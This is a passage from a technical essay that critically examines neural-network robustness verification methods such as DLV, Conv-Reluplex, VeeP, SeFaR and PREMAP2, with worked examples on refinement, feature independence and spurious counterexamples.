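2. It determines the manipulations. At every later layer, they must refine those of the layer before.
3. It searches the region. If it finds a class change, it reports an adversarial example and stops. Otherwise it reports that the network is safe for this region and these manipulations, and moves to layer k+1.

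The run also ends when it reaches the output layer without finding a class change. It searches deeper layers only for images that have passed every earlier search. If refinement were exact, the result at the last layer would imply all the earlier results, and the earlier searches would only catch class changes sooner.

Huang and colleagues write that the procedure typically starts at the input layer. In their experiments, it started there only on the network for points in the plane and on one MNIST image in a comparison with two attack algorithms. The other searches started at layer 1 on the networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and at layer 2 on VGG16. Starting at a hidden layer lets the user search learned features directly, but it leaves η₀ undefined, so the chain of implications stops at the starting layer. When DLV reported an MNIST network safe "for all k ≥ 1", the verdict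 did not refer to any particular set of images around the original.

DLV uses Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, to check both the region condition and refinement. An SMT solver takes a logical formula that can include arithmetic and looks for values that make it true, or shows that none exist. The region condition is a statement about all activations in ηₖ₋₁. Refinement is harder to check because its formula states that *for every* activation and manipulation at layer k−1 *there exists* a suitable sequence at layer k.

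During the search, Z3 works back one layer at a time and only has to find inputs that produce the changed activations, so the formulas need no "for every". This keeps each formula small but doesn't reduce the number of activations to check. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed for verification still grows exponentially with the number of features and is prohibitive for larger images.

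### Approximate refinement

In practice, DLV replaces exact refinement with refinement to a precision ε (Definition 9), because Huang and colleagues found that exact refinement "easily" led to spans so small that the search took an unacceptable amount of computation. The sequence at layer k must still start at φₖ(b), but instead of having to be its endpoint, φₖ(b′) only needs to lie inside the rectangle of the last step, whose two ends must be at most ε apart. DLV keeps the region it has already chosen and adjusts the size of the spans, their number and the maximum length of the sequences until Z3 can satisfy the resulting formula.

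With v = 1.5u + 1 and ε = 1, a span of 1 now qualifies. The search at layer k visits v = 1, 2 and 3, and the target 2.5 lies between 2 and 3.

Theorem 3 fails under this weaker definition. Suppose the later layers change the class only when v is between 2.4 and 2.6. At layer k−1, the step to u = 1 gives v = 2.5, so the search there finds the class change. At layer k, the search checks v = 1, 2 and 3, which all keep the original class. The network is therefore safe with respect to the manipulations at layer k but not at layer k−1, which contradicts the theorem.

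This example would not cause a problem in a run that had already searched layer k−1, because DLV would have stopped there. But it weakens the reason for searching deeper layers. Under exact refinement, the search at layer k rechecks everything the previous search checked and adds new activations in between. Under approximate refinement, it can skip activations that the previous search checked, so it may miss something a shallower search would find. A "safe" verdict at the last layer therefore does not guarantee "safe" verdicts at the earlier layers.

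How much this matters depends on ε. Huang and colleagues set it to 0.1 for the network that classifies points in the plane and to 1.0 for the four image networks, where the span at the starting layer was also 1.0.

A Lipschitz constant L for the margin over the layers after k could repair the argument. The target φₖ(b′) is within ε of the last activation in the sequence, so if the margin at that activation is above Lε, b′ must have the same class as x. DLV does not check this. Its ε limits the distance between two activations, but without L that limit does not establish whether they have the same class.

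### The class change in the plane

Huang and colleagues follow the search from the input into a hidden layer and draw both grids in only one experiment, which uses points above and below a curve. They trained the network on 5,000 points. At layer 0, with steps of 1.0, all nine grid points in the square η₀ around (3.59, 1.11) had the same class, so DLV moved on to the next layer, even though the class changes inside the square.

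The search selected units 17 and 19 from the 20 units in layer 1. The new region extended 3.6 above and below unit 17's original value and 3.52 above and below unit 19's. Huang and colleagues state that this region satisfies the region condition with η₀ and that the new manipulations are a refinement by layer. They then mapped the hidden grid back to the plane, where it includes a point with a different class. The network was therefore safe with respect to the manipulations at layer 0 but unsafe with respect to those at layer 1.

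The steps became much finer when the search moved to the hidden layer, so the change of layer may not be the only reason the search succeeded. With ε = 0.1, Definition 9 allows no hidden step longer than 0.1, so crossing the range of unit 17, which is 7.2 wide, takes at least 72 steps, compared with two for the input square.

The hidden layer adds very little in this network. Before the ReLU, units 17 and 19 are both weighted sums of the same two input coordinates. As long as both stay above zero and their weights are not proportional, each pair of values for the two units corresponds to exactly one input point. A grid over the two units is then a slanted grid over the input, and DLV could have checked the same points in layer 0.

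A finer upright grid would also have worked. The network's scores are continuous, so the region of the square with the other class has some area, and a grid with small enough spacing must have a point in that region. If the region contains a disc of radius 0.1, a spacing of 0.14 is fine enough. Even a spacing of 0.1 requires only 441 points for the whole square, which this small network could classify almost instantly. Because the experiment doesn't include such a grid, it is evidence that finer steps find more class changes, but not that searching deeper layers does.

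Images are the important test of whether hidden layers help the search. Going from three values per pixel to five raises the number of MNIST candidates from 3⁷⁸⁴ to 5⁷⁸⁴, so simply refining the grid is infeasible. A hidden layer might help by narrowing the search to a few combinations of pixels that matter. The experiment can't test this because its inputs have only two coordinates, which leaves nothing to select.

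Verifiers can also refine at the input without a uniform grid. ReluVal, which Liu and colleagues discuss alongside DLV, calculates bounds on the outputs for a whole range of inputs. When the bounds are inconclusive, it halves the range of the input dimension that it estimates has the most influence on the output, and calculates new bounds for each half. This concentrates the extra work on influential dimensions, much as DLV is meant to do with hidden units, but still covers the whole original input region.

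Later searches by some of DLV's developers also work at the input. In a 2018 talk, Kwiatkowska described one that treats the choice of changes as a game and produces successively tighter lower and upper bounds on the maximum safe radius. The bounds are guaranteed to converge only in the limit, but they apply directly to images, without a chain of hidden regions.

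## Feature size and number of features: cost and coverage

The first hidden layer of DLV's MNIST network has 21,632 dimensions. Even with three values for each, a grid over the whole layer would have more than 10^10,000 points, so DLV changes only a small selection of them. It divides the selected dimensions into features, groups of dimensions that it changes together. The size of the selection and the size of the groups determine how much computation a search needs and how much of the region it examines.

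### Four settings

The user sets the number of dimensions in each feature, the overall limit on dimensions, the span s of a step, and the number m of steps to each side. A selected dimension can move by up to s × m in either direction and takes 2m + 1 values.

A higher limit adds dimensions to the region. More steps of the same span widen the region, while more steps of a proportionally smaller span make the grid finer without changing the region. The feature size affects only which grid points DLV visits, not the region or the grid itself.

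For all four image networks, Huang and colleagues used features of five dimensions, a span of 1 and one step to each side. They limited the number of dimensions to 150 for MNIST, 500 for CIFAR-10, 1,000 for traffic signs and 20,000 for VGG16. Because the feature size never varied, the experiments don't show whether five is a good choice. Trying other sizes now requires old software, because their program needs Python 2.7 and does not work well with version 2 of the Keras library, according to the code page by Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, *DLV (Deep Learning Verification)*.

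### Which dimensions DLV selects

At the starting layer, DLV selects the units whose values are furthest from the average, up to the limit. Suppose a layer has five units with the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.4, which average 0.6. With a limit of two, DLV would select the most active unit, which is 1.8 from the average, and the least active unit, which is 0.6 away.

This ranking ignores the weights of the later layers, so it can select a unit with an extreme value that hardly affects the class scores and leave out a unit near the average that feeds into a large weight. When the aim is to find a misclassification, a poor selection only slows the search. It matters more for verification, because units outside the selection keep their original values, so the search misses any class change that requires changing one of them.

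At the next layer, DLV applies the same rule among the units that each selected unit feeds. Two selected units can lead to the same pick, so the number of selected units can fall from layer to layer but not rise. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every input, so the published formula, taken literally, would select only one unit. But DLV selected two units, 17 and 19, in a fully connected layer of the network for points in the plane, so the program must do something that the formula leaves out.

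### Joint and separate changes

A manipulation raises or lowers each dimension by one span or leaves it unchanged. A feature with five dimensions therefore has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 manipulations, excluding the one that changes nothing. Treating 150 dimensions as a single feature gives 3¹⁵⁰ − 1, or about 3.7 × 10⁷¹. If DLV splits them into thirty separate features of five dimensions each, it has 30 × 242 = 7,260 manipulations to check. Adding five more dimensions adds 242 manipulations if they form a separate feature, but multiplies the total by about 243 if they join the single large one.

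The table applies the same arithmetic to other feature sizes, always with 150 dimensions and one step of span 1 to each side. The search varies the units in a feature together, and the last column shows what share of the 11,175 possible pairs of units are in the same feature.

| Dimensions per feature | Features | Manipulations to check | Pairs varied together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 300 | 0% |
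| 5 | 30 | 7,260 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 15 | 885,720 | 6.0% |
| 15 | 10 | 143,489,060 | 9.4% |
| 30 | 5 | about 10¹⁵ | 19.5% |
| 150 | 1 | about 3.7 × 10⁷¹ | 100% |

Using larger features is an inefficient way to increase coverage. Increasing the feature size from five dimensions to fifteen makes the search almost 20,000 times as long, and more than 90% of the pairs of dimensions still never vary together.

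Finer steps also increase the number of checks. With a step of 0.1 over [−1, 1], each dimension takes 21 values, so a single five-dimensional feature has 21⁵ = 4,084,101 grid points and thirty features have about 122.5 million. At 100 checks per second, the 7,260 manipulations with a span of 1 would take 73 seconds, and the finer grid would take two weeks. The search is practical largely because it uses the coarser span, which leaves wide gaps between the grid points.

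### The independence assumption

Splitting the search into features is valid only if the features are independent, so Huang and colleagues require them to share no dimensions and to make up the whole region when combined. DLV then replaces the check of the whole region with two smaller checks, one that the class does not change within any feature and one that a chosen point from each feature has the original class.

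"Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks" treats natural images as a high-dimensional surface, or manifold. This manifold contains other surfaces, usually with fewer dimensions, that represent features such as the red frame of a street sign. On this basis, the paper argues that DLV can change features one by one in any order if they appear independently of each other.

The split requires that whenever a combination of changes alters the network's class, at least one of those changes would alter it alone. Features can appear independently in images, as when a sign has a red frame whether the background is light or dark, without the network meeting this requirement.

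A network can easily lack this property. Let a and b be the changes in two features, each between −1 and 1, and let the margin of the original class be

g = 1.5 − a − b.

Raising a by 1 leaves a margin of 0.5, and so does raising b by 1. Raising both gives a margin of −0.5, which changes the class. Checking each feature separately therefore finds no class change, even though the network is not safe for the region. The two effects are independent, since raising a lowers the margin by the same amount whatever b is, but the class depends on their total.

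If effects always added up like this, the remedy would take little computation. For each competing class, the search could record the largest fall in the margin that each feature causes and subtract all of these falls from the original margin. In the example, two separate searches would expose the problem, since 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. DLV's check, however, records only whether the class changed. The remedy would also give no guarantee for a real network, where a later ReLU unit may stay at zero until two features together push its input above zero.

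The way units are grouped into features is another weakness. The selection rule does not ensure that a feature's five units correspond to a red frame or any other visible part of the image. The groups are also small compared with the number of units that a single pixel affects. A pixel away from the edge lies under nine positions of a 3 × 3 filter, so with 32 filters it feeds 288 units of the first layer, almost twice the limit of 150. An ordinary disturbance of the image will therefore change many of these features at once.

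### Single-path and multi-path search

In practice, a *single-path* DLV search changes features in a fixed order, starting with the most prominent, and keeps earlier changes instead of returning to the original activation for each feature. DLV reported misclassifications after dozens of dimensional changes on MNIST and 6,346 on VGG16, which would be impossible if it changed only one five-dimensional feature.

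Accumulation lets the search find some joint effects. In the example, if the search explores a first, finds no class change and keeps a = 1, then the margin is −0.5 when it tries b = 1, and it finds the failure. If it had kept a = −1, the margin at b = 1 would be 1.5, and the search would have missed the failure. The definition requires one point from each feature but does not specify which.

The order of exploration also matters. Suppose the chosen points are a = −1 and b = 1. A search that explores a first misses the failure, but one that explores b first keeps b = 1 and then finds the failure at a = 1. A *multi-path* search tries different orders and can find such failures. It still misses the failure if the chosen points are a = −1 and b = −1, because the margin then stays positive in either order.

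Thirty features can be explored in about 2.7 × 10³² orders, but many of these repeat the same work, because the starting activation for each feature depends only on which of the other 29 DLV has already moved. With one fixed point per feature, there are 2²⁹ starting activations for each feature and at most 30 × 2²⁹ × 242, or 3.9 × 10¹², manipulations in all. An exhaustive search over orders would therefore be far too large to run on a laptop, and it would still cover only a negligible part of the grid's 3.7 × 10⁷¹ joint combinations.

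DLV therefore samples the paths with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that tries random continuations and returns more often to promising branches. Huang and colleagues note that it is guaranteed to converge with infinite sampling. For a related search over pixels, Wu (2020), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, links convergence to full exploration of the tree, which has roughly 1,000²⁰ nodes for small images and 50,000¹⁰⁰ for ImageNet. No run will come close to exploring a tree that large, so a sampled search can find a failure but cannot rule one out.

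The evidence that searching more paths finds misclassified images closer to the original is weak. Huang and colleagues compared multi-path DLV with the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), an attack that uses derivatives to choose which pixels to change. Both methods altered a handwritten 7 so that the network classified it as a 3. DLV's image was slightly closer to the original, with an L2 distance of 0.14 instead of 0.17 and an L1 distance of 0.02 instead of 0.03. However, this comparison used one image, DLV searched the input layer, and single-path DLV was not included.

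### How many dimensions it takes to change the class

In the largest experiment, Huang and colleagues ran a single-path search at the first hidden layer on 500 randomly chosen MNIST images, allowing up to 75, 150 or 450 dimensions to change. They also ran JSMA and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the network's error.

| Method and setting | Images misclassified | Average L2 distance | Average L1 distance |
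|---|---|---|---|
| DLV, 75 dimensions | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV, 150 dimensions | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV, 450 dimensions | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The distances are between input images and appear to be averages per pixel, since shifting 784 pixels by 0.1 each would otherwise give an L1 distance of up to 78. They cover only the images for which a method found a misclassification, so part of the rise from 0.19 to 0.27 may come from harder images whose class DLV could change only with the higher limit.

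The success rates are more informative about coverage. DLV found no misclassification for 105 of the 500 images with a limit of 150 dimensions, and for only 10 with a limit of 450. At least 95 images therefore passed the smaller search but failed the larger one, although both used the same layer, span and selection rule. For most of the images that passed at 150 dimensions, the result reflected the limit more than the network's robustness.

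Where DLV and FGSM both succeeded on almost every image, DLV was the better attack because its average distances were smaller. JSMA succeeded slightly more often than DLV and with much smaller changes. Since JSMA works directly on pixels, this is evidence that extreme hidden values are not an especially good guide to fragile directions, at least on this network.

Huang and colleagues showed the effect of the limit on one CIFAR-10 image by allowing 25, 45, 65, 85, 105, 125 and 145 dimensions of the first hidden layer to change. For each setting, they mapped a point near the edge of the region back to a picture. They write that the network was safe for "the first 7 images" and classified the last as a truck. Seven settings plus the original make eight pictures, so the class probably changed between 125 and 145 dimensions. That step added only four features of five dimensions each. The series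 does not show whether those four would have changed the class alone or only together with the first 25 features, so it cannot be used to test whether the features are independent.

On VGG16, they used DLV to search the second layer for changes that would alter the classification of two photographs of street signs. The network classified one as a "bird house" after changes to 6,346 of the layer's 3,211,264 dimensions (0.2%). For the other, DLV found no class change with 20,000 dimensions and reported it safe, a result that covers only the selected dimensions. They suggest that changing its class would take more complex manipulations involving more dimensions. The MNIST results make this plausible, because tripling the limit there changed most of the "no failure" results.

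### Run times and shares of a layer

All these searches ran on a laptop with a 2.7 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory. DLV took one to two minutes per image in the 500-image experiment. JSMA took about ten minutes, but it tried all ten classes as targets. FGSM was the fastest because it processes many images together. On CIFAR-10, with 500 dimensions, finding a misclassification took between a few seconds and 20 minutes. For traffic signs, the multi-path search needed about 20 minutes to turn a stop sign into a speed limit, but only seconds to turn an 80-mile limit into a 30-mile one. Huang and colleagues report no times for VGG16.

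Other searches have since done the same task much faster. Wu, who also helped develop DLV, compared several tools on 1,000 test images and found that a newer one, DeepTRE, produced misclassified MNIST images about 1,050 times as fast as DLV. That figure, like most of DLV's own times, is based on how long it takes to find a failure, whereas a search that finds none has to go through everything it set out to check.

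DLV covers about the same share of a layer's dimensions on the MNIST and VGG16 networks, despite their difference in size. The limit of 150 dimensions is 0.69% of the MNIST network's first hidden layer, and the limit of 20,000 is 0.62% of VGG16's second layer. DLV covers a far smaller share of the possible combinations of changes. A single path through thirty features checks 7,260 of 3.7 × 10⁷¹ joint changes, and on VGG16, 4,000 features give 968,000 manipulations out of about 10^9,542.

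Huang and colleagues conclude that verification is "exponential in the number of features". This is true if features can interact, because each feature of five dimensions has 243 possible states, so m features have 243^m combinations. Under the split, computation grows exponentially with the size of the features but only in proportion to their number. This makes the search fast, but verification avoids exponential growth in the number of features only if the independence assumption holds.

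### Features a person can see

Other researchers use "feature" to mean a visible property of the image. Their results are easier to interpret than a result about 150 units, but each approach restricts what it checks in a different way.

Wu divides the pixels of an image into parts, such as the sky, trees, cat and grass in a photograph. The search is a game in which one player picks a part and the other changes pixels within it. When the players cooperate, they look for the smallest change that alters the class, and they can spread it over several parts. When they compete, the first player tries to confine the second to the part where it is hardest to alter the class. A developer can learn from the result that the network is fragile to changes in the cat but robust to changes in the grass.

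Her illustration also shows the problem with treating the parts as independent. Changing the class takes three pixels if they must all lie in the sky, four in the trees, three in the cat and five in the grass. If the pixels can lie in different parts, two are enough. A check that examined each part separately, allowing two changes in each, would miss this change of class.

Dividing the image does not remove any pixel changes from the search, because the cooperative game lets the players combine parts freely. Wu proves that the running time is polynomial in the ratio of the search radius to the step size but exponential in the number of input dimensions, so for larger images the method gives only upper and lower bounds.

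A feature can also be a single quantity that affects the whole picture. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) treats brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness this way. Changing the brightness may alter all 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture, but one number specifies the change. The pictures to verify therefore form a one-dimensional curve through the space of images.

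The tool VeeP splits the range of brightness into intervals and passes each one to an existing verifier, which covers all the real values in it. VeeP uses the outcomes and running times of earlier intervals to predict how large the next one should be. With a 90-minute limit, it verified on average at least 96% of the largest certifiable range in 29 minutes. Repeatedly halving the intervals reached 74% in 54 minutes, and splitting them evenly reached 73% in 62 minutes. The tests included AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier.

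VeeP can vary several features together, so it does not need to assume that they are independent. The number of checks still grows exponentially with the number of features. If each range needs ten intervals, one feature takes ten checks and five features take 100,000. This is manageable because the search has only five dimensions, however many pixels the image has. VeeP verifies whole intervals, so it leaves no gaps between grid points, though it stops once it fails on an interval of a preset minimum size and assumes that the network is not robust there. Its proofs cover only images produced by varying the chosen features, so a proof for all brightness levels does not cover an image in which one pixel has changed.

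*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) tests the richest features, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead, the background or the weather, but offers no proof. A diffusion model, which generates and edits images from text instructions, changes one named property and leaves the rest of the scene as it is. The tool, SeFaR, then checks whether the network still meets a requirement, for example that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in its lane.

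The researchers started with 100 images for each requirement and edited each image ten times per feature. Automatic checks found that 93.4% of the edited images still met the conditions under which the requirement applies. On average, 16.3% of the tests revealed a failure. Making the vehicle ahead green caused the driving network to fail in 39.7% of cases, a result that a developer can act on. But ten edits are a small sample of the ways a background can change, and which ones appear depends on the image generator, so a feature with no failures in these tests could still cause failures under other edits.

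SeFaR also measures how feature changes combine. For the requirement that a car in the leftmost lane must not steer left, changes in lighting caused failures in 29.1% of tests, changes to a traffic light pole in 26.7%, and both together in 51.3%. If the two changes caused failures independently, about 48% of the combined tests would fail, so an interaction between them is not needed to explain most of the increase. Mozumder and colleagues nevertheless take the increase as a sign that combined changes amplify the network's vulnerability.

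Their result for green trucks is better evidence of an interaction. Green alone caused failures in 39.7% of tests and a change to a truck alone caused them in 10.5%, but the two together caused them in only 25.5%. The change to a truck apparently prevented some of the failures that green alone would have caused. DLV's single-path search keeps earlier changes while it explores later features, so it could miss a failure for the same reason, even one that a single feature would cause by itself.

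## What an unsafe verdict at a hidden layer implies

A class change at a hidden layer means that the search has found a set of activations that the later layers assign to a different class. The search has not yet found an image that fools the network, because some activations do not correspond to any image, and others correspond only to images that look nothing like the original.

### An activation that no input produces

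Adding an output rule to the two-unit network, with h1 = max(0, x) and h2 = max(0, −x), shows the problem. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let the network predict class B if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.5 and class A otherwise. At least one unit is always zero, so h1 + h2 equals |x|, which is at most 1 in this region. Every input there gets class A, so the network is locally robust.

Each hidden unit takes every value from 0 to 1, so the smallest box that contains all the activations is the square [0, 1] × [0, 1]. Its corner (1, 1) sums to 2 and gives class B, so the network is unsafe at layer 1 for this region. But no input produces (1, 1), because x would have to be both 1 and −1.

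A *spurious counterexample* is a hidden activation that changes the class but that no input in the input region produces. The activation (1, 1) is one. Any box that covers all the activations must include the whole square, so excluding this corner requires another shape, such as the triangle below the line h1 + h2 = 1. Proving that a covering region is safe proves that the inputs are safe, but a violation in that region does not prove that any of the inputs changes the class.

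### Three possible outcomes

Whether a class change is spurious depends on the preimage of the activation a, written Pre₀(a), which is the set of all inputs that produce a. Huang and colleagues state the test as follows: if the intersection of Pre₀(a) and the input region η₀ is empty, the counterexample is spurious.

An empty intersection can arise in two ways, which makes three outcomes in all. The table takes its examples from the two-unit network.

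| Inputs that produce the activation | Example | What it shows about the network |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | The later layers would change the class, but no input makes them do so at this activation |
| Only inputs outside the region | (1.6, 0) when x is in [−1, 1] | The class changes, but further away than the property allows |
| At least one input inside the region | (1.6, 0) when x is in [−2, 2] | The network is not locally robust |

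If no input image produces the activation, the class change is no evidence against the classifier's robustness to altered images. It would matter only if something other than the image, such as a hardware fault, could disturb the hidden values.

The activation (1.6, 0) lies outside the unit square, but a search with a looser box would reach it. DLV widens its boxes until they cover the earlier region, so it can easily include such points. Only x = 1.6 produces this activation. If the original input is 0.2, the class changes at a distance of 1.4, so the maximum safe radius is at most 1.4 (the true value is 1.3). This does not refute robustness within [−1, 1]. With images, the network may even be right to classify the distant input differently, as when a handwritten 6 has been altered enough to become an 8.

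When an input inside the region produces the activation, that input is a counterexample to local robustness.

All inputs in an activation's preimage have the same class because they give the later layers identical values. Any one of them is enough to classify the activation, but not to decide whether it is spurious, because a solver may return an input outside the region when another lies inside it. The solver has to search within the region to decide that.

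This test needs an input region, and DLV has none when it starts at a hidden layer. Huang and colleagues propose instead checking whether the preimage contains any input with a different class from the original. Since every input in the preimage has the same class as a, this check only determines whether any input produces a. When DLV starts at a hidden layer, an "unsafe" verdict therefore shows that a differently classified, and possibly misclassified, input exists, but not that it lies within a radius chosen in advance. Huang and colleagues measured the distances or looked at the pictures afterwards.

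### How DLV maps an activation back

DLV works backwards from the changed activation at layer k. It looks for an activation at layer k−1 that produces the changed one and lies in the region ηₖ₋₁, then for an activation at layer k−2 that produces the one at layer k−1, and so on down to an input. For piecewise linear layers, such as convolution and ReLU, DLV encodes each step as a formula for the solver Z3. For sigmoid units, which are invertible, it applies the inverse directly. If Z3 finds no solution at some step, DLV discards the activation.

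Huang and colleagues consider this safe, reasoning that such an activation has no corresponding input. That follows if the changed layer is layer 1, because there is only one step back to the input. With more steps, it follows only if the solver tries alternatives to its earlier choices, which they do not describe in the published procedure.

Suppose the two-unit network has a second hidden layer with a single unit, v = h1 + h2, and DLV is searching for an input that gives v = 1. At layer 1, the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give v = 1. Z3 may return (0.5, 0.5), which no x produces. The last step then fails and DLV discards v = 1, although x = 1 produces it. A single formula for both layers would avoid this mistake but lose the small formulas that make the layer-by-layer approach attractive.

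Even at layer 1, a perturbed activation may not correspond to any image. DLV counts ReLU as a separate layer, so layer 1 of its MNIST network is apparently the convolution alone, and its values are linear functions of the pixels. At each position, 32 filters read the same nine pixels. If nine of the filters are linearly independent, their values determine all nine pixels and therefore the other 23 values. In that case, no image can produce an activation in which one of those 23 values rises by 1 and all other values stay the same.

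An exact test would therefore discard practically every activation that DLV tries at this layer. Yet with a limit of 450 dimensions, DLV found misclassified images for 98% of its test images. The program probably requires Z3 to match only the units it has changed, while the image determines the rest. If so, the image's real activation differs from the one DLV chose, and it may lie outside η₁, where unselected units keep their original values. The verdict is still correct about the image, because DLV classifies the image by running the whole network on it, but it does not apply to the chosen region at layer 1.

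Max-pooling needs its own rule because it keeps only the largest value in each window. DLV handles it together with the neighbouring layer, replacing only the largest value and reusing the others from the original image's activation. For example, a 2 × 2 window with the values 1, 1, 5 and 6 has a pooled value of 6. To raise the pooled value to 8, DLV can replace the 6 with an 8. To lower it to 4, DLV would have to lower both the 5 and the 6, because replacing only the 6 would leave a pooled value of 5.

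These faults mostly affect "safe" verdicts, because when DLV wrongly discards a reachable activation, it never examines a possible failure. An "unsafe" verdict comes with an input whose class DLV has checked, so faulty mapping cannot make DLV report a failure in a network that never changes class.

### Rebuilding an image with Conv-Reluplex

Conv-Reluplex, the framework by Xu and colleagues, first searches for a class change without involving the convolutional part of the network, then tries to reconstruct an image from the result.

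Reluplex searches the fully connected layers for a class change, with each pooled value free to move by up to δ. If it finds one, the result is an "intermediate adversarial example", which is a list of pooled values rather than an image. To reconstruct an image from these values, Conv-Reluplex also uses the original image's pre-pooling feature maps, which it has stored.

An unpooling step then estimates the feature maps before pooling. For a window with the target value α, every original value x above α becomes α, and every other value stays as it is:

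x → α if x > α, and x → x if x ≤ α.

For the window 1, 1, 5, 6 and a target of 4, Conv-Reluplex lowers both large values to give 1, 1, 4, 4, so it handles the case where DLV's rule fails.

The last step, which Xu and colleagues call deconvolution, looks for pixel values that produce these feature maps. Where a feature has a positive value Y after the ReLU, the weighted sum of the pixels plus the bias must equal Y. Where the feature is zero, that sum must be zero or less. Every pixel must lie between 0 and 1. These conditions are linear, so a linear program can find pixel values that satisfy them or show that none exist. If none exist, Conv-Reluplex discards the intermediate example as spurious. In a network with several convolutional and pooling layers, it repeats both steps for each.

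The experiments use an MNIST network with 94.98% test accuracy and a little over 4,000 ReLUs. The handwritten 6 kept its class at δ = 0.2 but could become a 5 at δ = 0.3. Both results concern the fully connected layers, and δ measures changes in pooled features, not pixels. The rebuilt image that Xu and colleagues show comes from an intermediate example at δ = 0.6 and is very noisy, but the 6 is still recognisable. They do not show an image for the failure at 0.3, so that failure may be spurious. The result at 0.2 is firmer because Reluplex found no class change anywhere in the box, whether or not an image could produce those feature values.

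### Distance and pooling in the rebuilt image

The linear program does not constrain the rebuilt image to be close to the original. When many images satisfy the conditions, Conv-Reluplex selects the one with the largest or smallest sum of pixel values, which favours bright or dark images regardless of how similar they are to the original.

Their own small example makes this easy to see. It has an image of 3 × 5 pixels and one filter, which gives three equations:

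- x₁ + x₃ + x₇ + x₁₁ + x₁₃ = 5
- x₂ + x₄ + x₈ + x₁₂ + x₁₄ = 5
- x₃ + x₅ + x₉ + x₁₃ + x₁₅ = 4

Pixels 6 and 10 appear in none of them. Minimising the sum sets both to 0 and maximising it sets both to 1, regardless of their original values. If both were originally 0.5, either choice would needlessly change each by half the full range.

One can repair this without leaving linear programming. Let x⁰ be the original image, and minimise a number t under the extra conditions

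−t ≤ xᵢ − xᵢ⁰ ≤ t for every pixel i.

The smallest possible t is the L∞ distance from the original image to the nearest image that produces the given feature maps. If t is at most d, that image lies in the input region and the counterexample is real. Without this step, Conv-Reluplex applies the same weak test as DLV without an input region.

As written, the unpooling formula has a different fault. It can lower the values in a window but never raise them. If the target for the window 1, 1, 5, 6 is 7, no value exceeds 7, so all four stay the same and the pooled value remains 6. If the class change found by Reluplex depends on an increase, the network may give the rebuilt image its original class. The rebuilt images therefore have to be run through the whole network before they count as counterexamples.

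DLV's rule works when the pooled value increases, and Conv-Reluplex's works when it decreases, so the two can be combined into a rule that always gives the right pooled value. If the target exceeds the old maximum, the combined rule raises the largest value to the target. Otherwise, it lowers every value above the target to the target.

Even so, this is only one of many ways to undo the pooling. A different value in the window could have reached 7, and the convolution may be able to produce that pattern but not the chosen one. When Conv-Reluplex finds that the linear program has no solution, this shows only that no image produces this particular set of feature maps. An image may still produce the pooled values, so the label "spurious" is premature. A complete test would require every value in a window to be at most α and at least one to equal α. With four candidates per window, the 4,608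 windows of DLV's MNIST network allow 4⁴⁶⁰⁸ combinations, or about 10²⁷⁷⁴. A solver can rule out many of them together, but the problem is no longer a single linear program.

### Retraining on the rebuilt images

Xu and colleagues generated 200 adversarial images for each of the digits 1, 3 and 6. They added 100 of each to a training set of ordinary digits and kept the rest for testing. Before retraining, the network classified none of the adversarial images correctly. Afterwards, it classified 99.65% correctly, while its accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 94.98% to 94.89%.

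The 0% is evidence that the pictures fool the original network despite the faulty unpooling formula. The formula's decreases may have been enough in these cases, or the program may differ from the formula. Xu and colleagues may also have kept only the images that worked. They do not report how many intermediate examples they discarded, so readers cannot tell how often a class change in the fully connected layers leads to a picture.

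The 99.65% is limited evidence that retraining made the network more robust, because the test images came from the same tool and the same three digits as the training images. The network may mainly have learned to recognise this kind of noise. Xu and colleagues also ran Reluplex again at δ = 0.6 on one image of each digit. The 3 and the 6, which could each turn into two other digits before retraining, could no longer change class. The 1 could turn into two other digits instead of five. This is better evidence, because Reluplex covers the whole box and not just the generated images. But retraining also changes the feature values. If they become larger, a change of 0.6 is relatively smaller, and the network can pass the same check without being harder to fool.

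### Approximating the preimage

DLV and Conv-Reluplex look for one input at a time and treat a failed search as proof that none exists. Enclosing the counterexample's preimage in a set that is easy to describe would be better. If that set contains no point of the input region, the counterexample is certainly spurious.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) develops methods for approximating such sets. Computing the exact preimage is intractable in high dimensions, so the paper's tool, PREMAP2, computes an inner and an outer approximation. Every input in the inner approximation gives the required output, and no input outside the outer approximation does.

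PREMAP2 gets these sets by replacing each ReLU with linear bounds. If the value z before a ReLU can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the output is at most (z − l)·u/(u − l). For the two-unit network with x in [−1, 1], this gives h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2. The test for the neighbourhood of (1, 1) requires both units to be at least 0.9. The bound on h1 then implies x ≥ 0.8, and the bound on h2 implies x ≤ −0.8. No x satisfies both, so the outer approximation is empty. This proves, without any search for an input, that (1, 1) and all the activations near it are spurious.

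When the bounds are too loose to decide, PREMAP2 picks a ReLU and splits the input region into the part where that ReLU is active and the part where it is not. The ReLU is exactly linear in each part, so the bounds become tighter.

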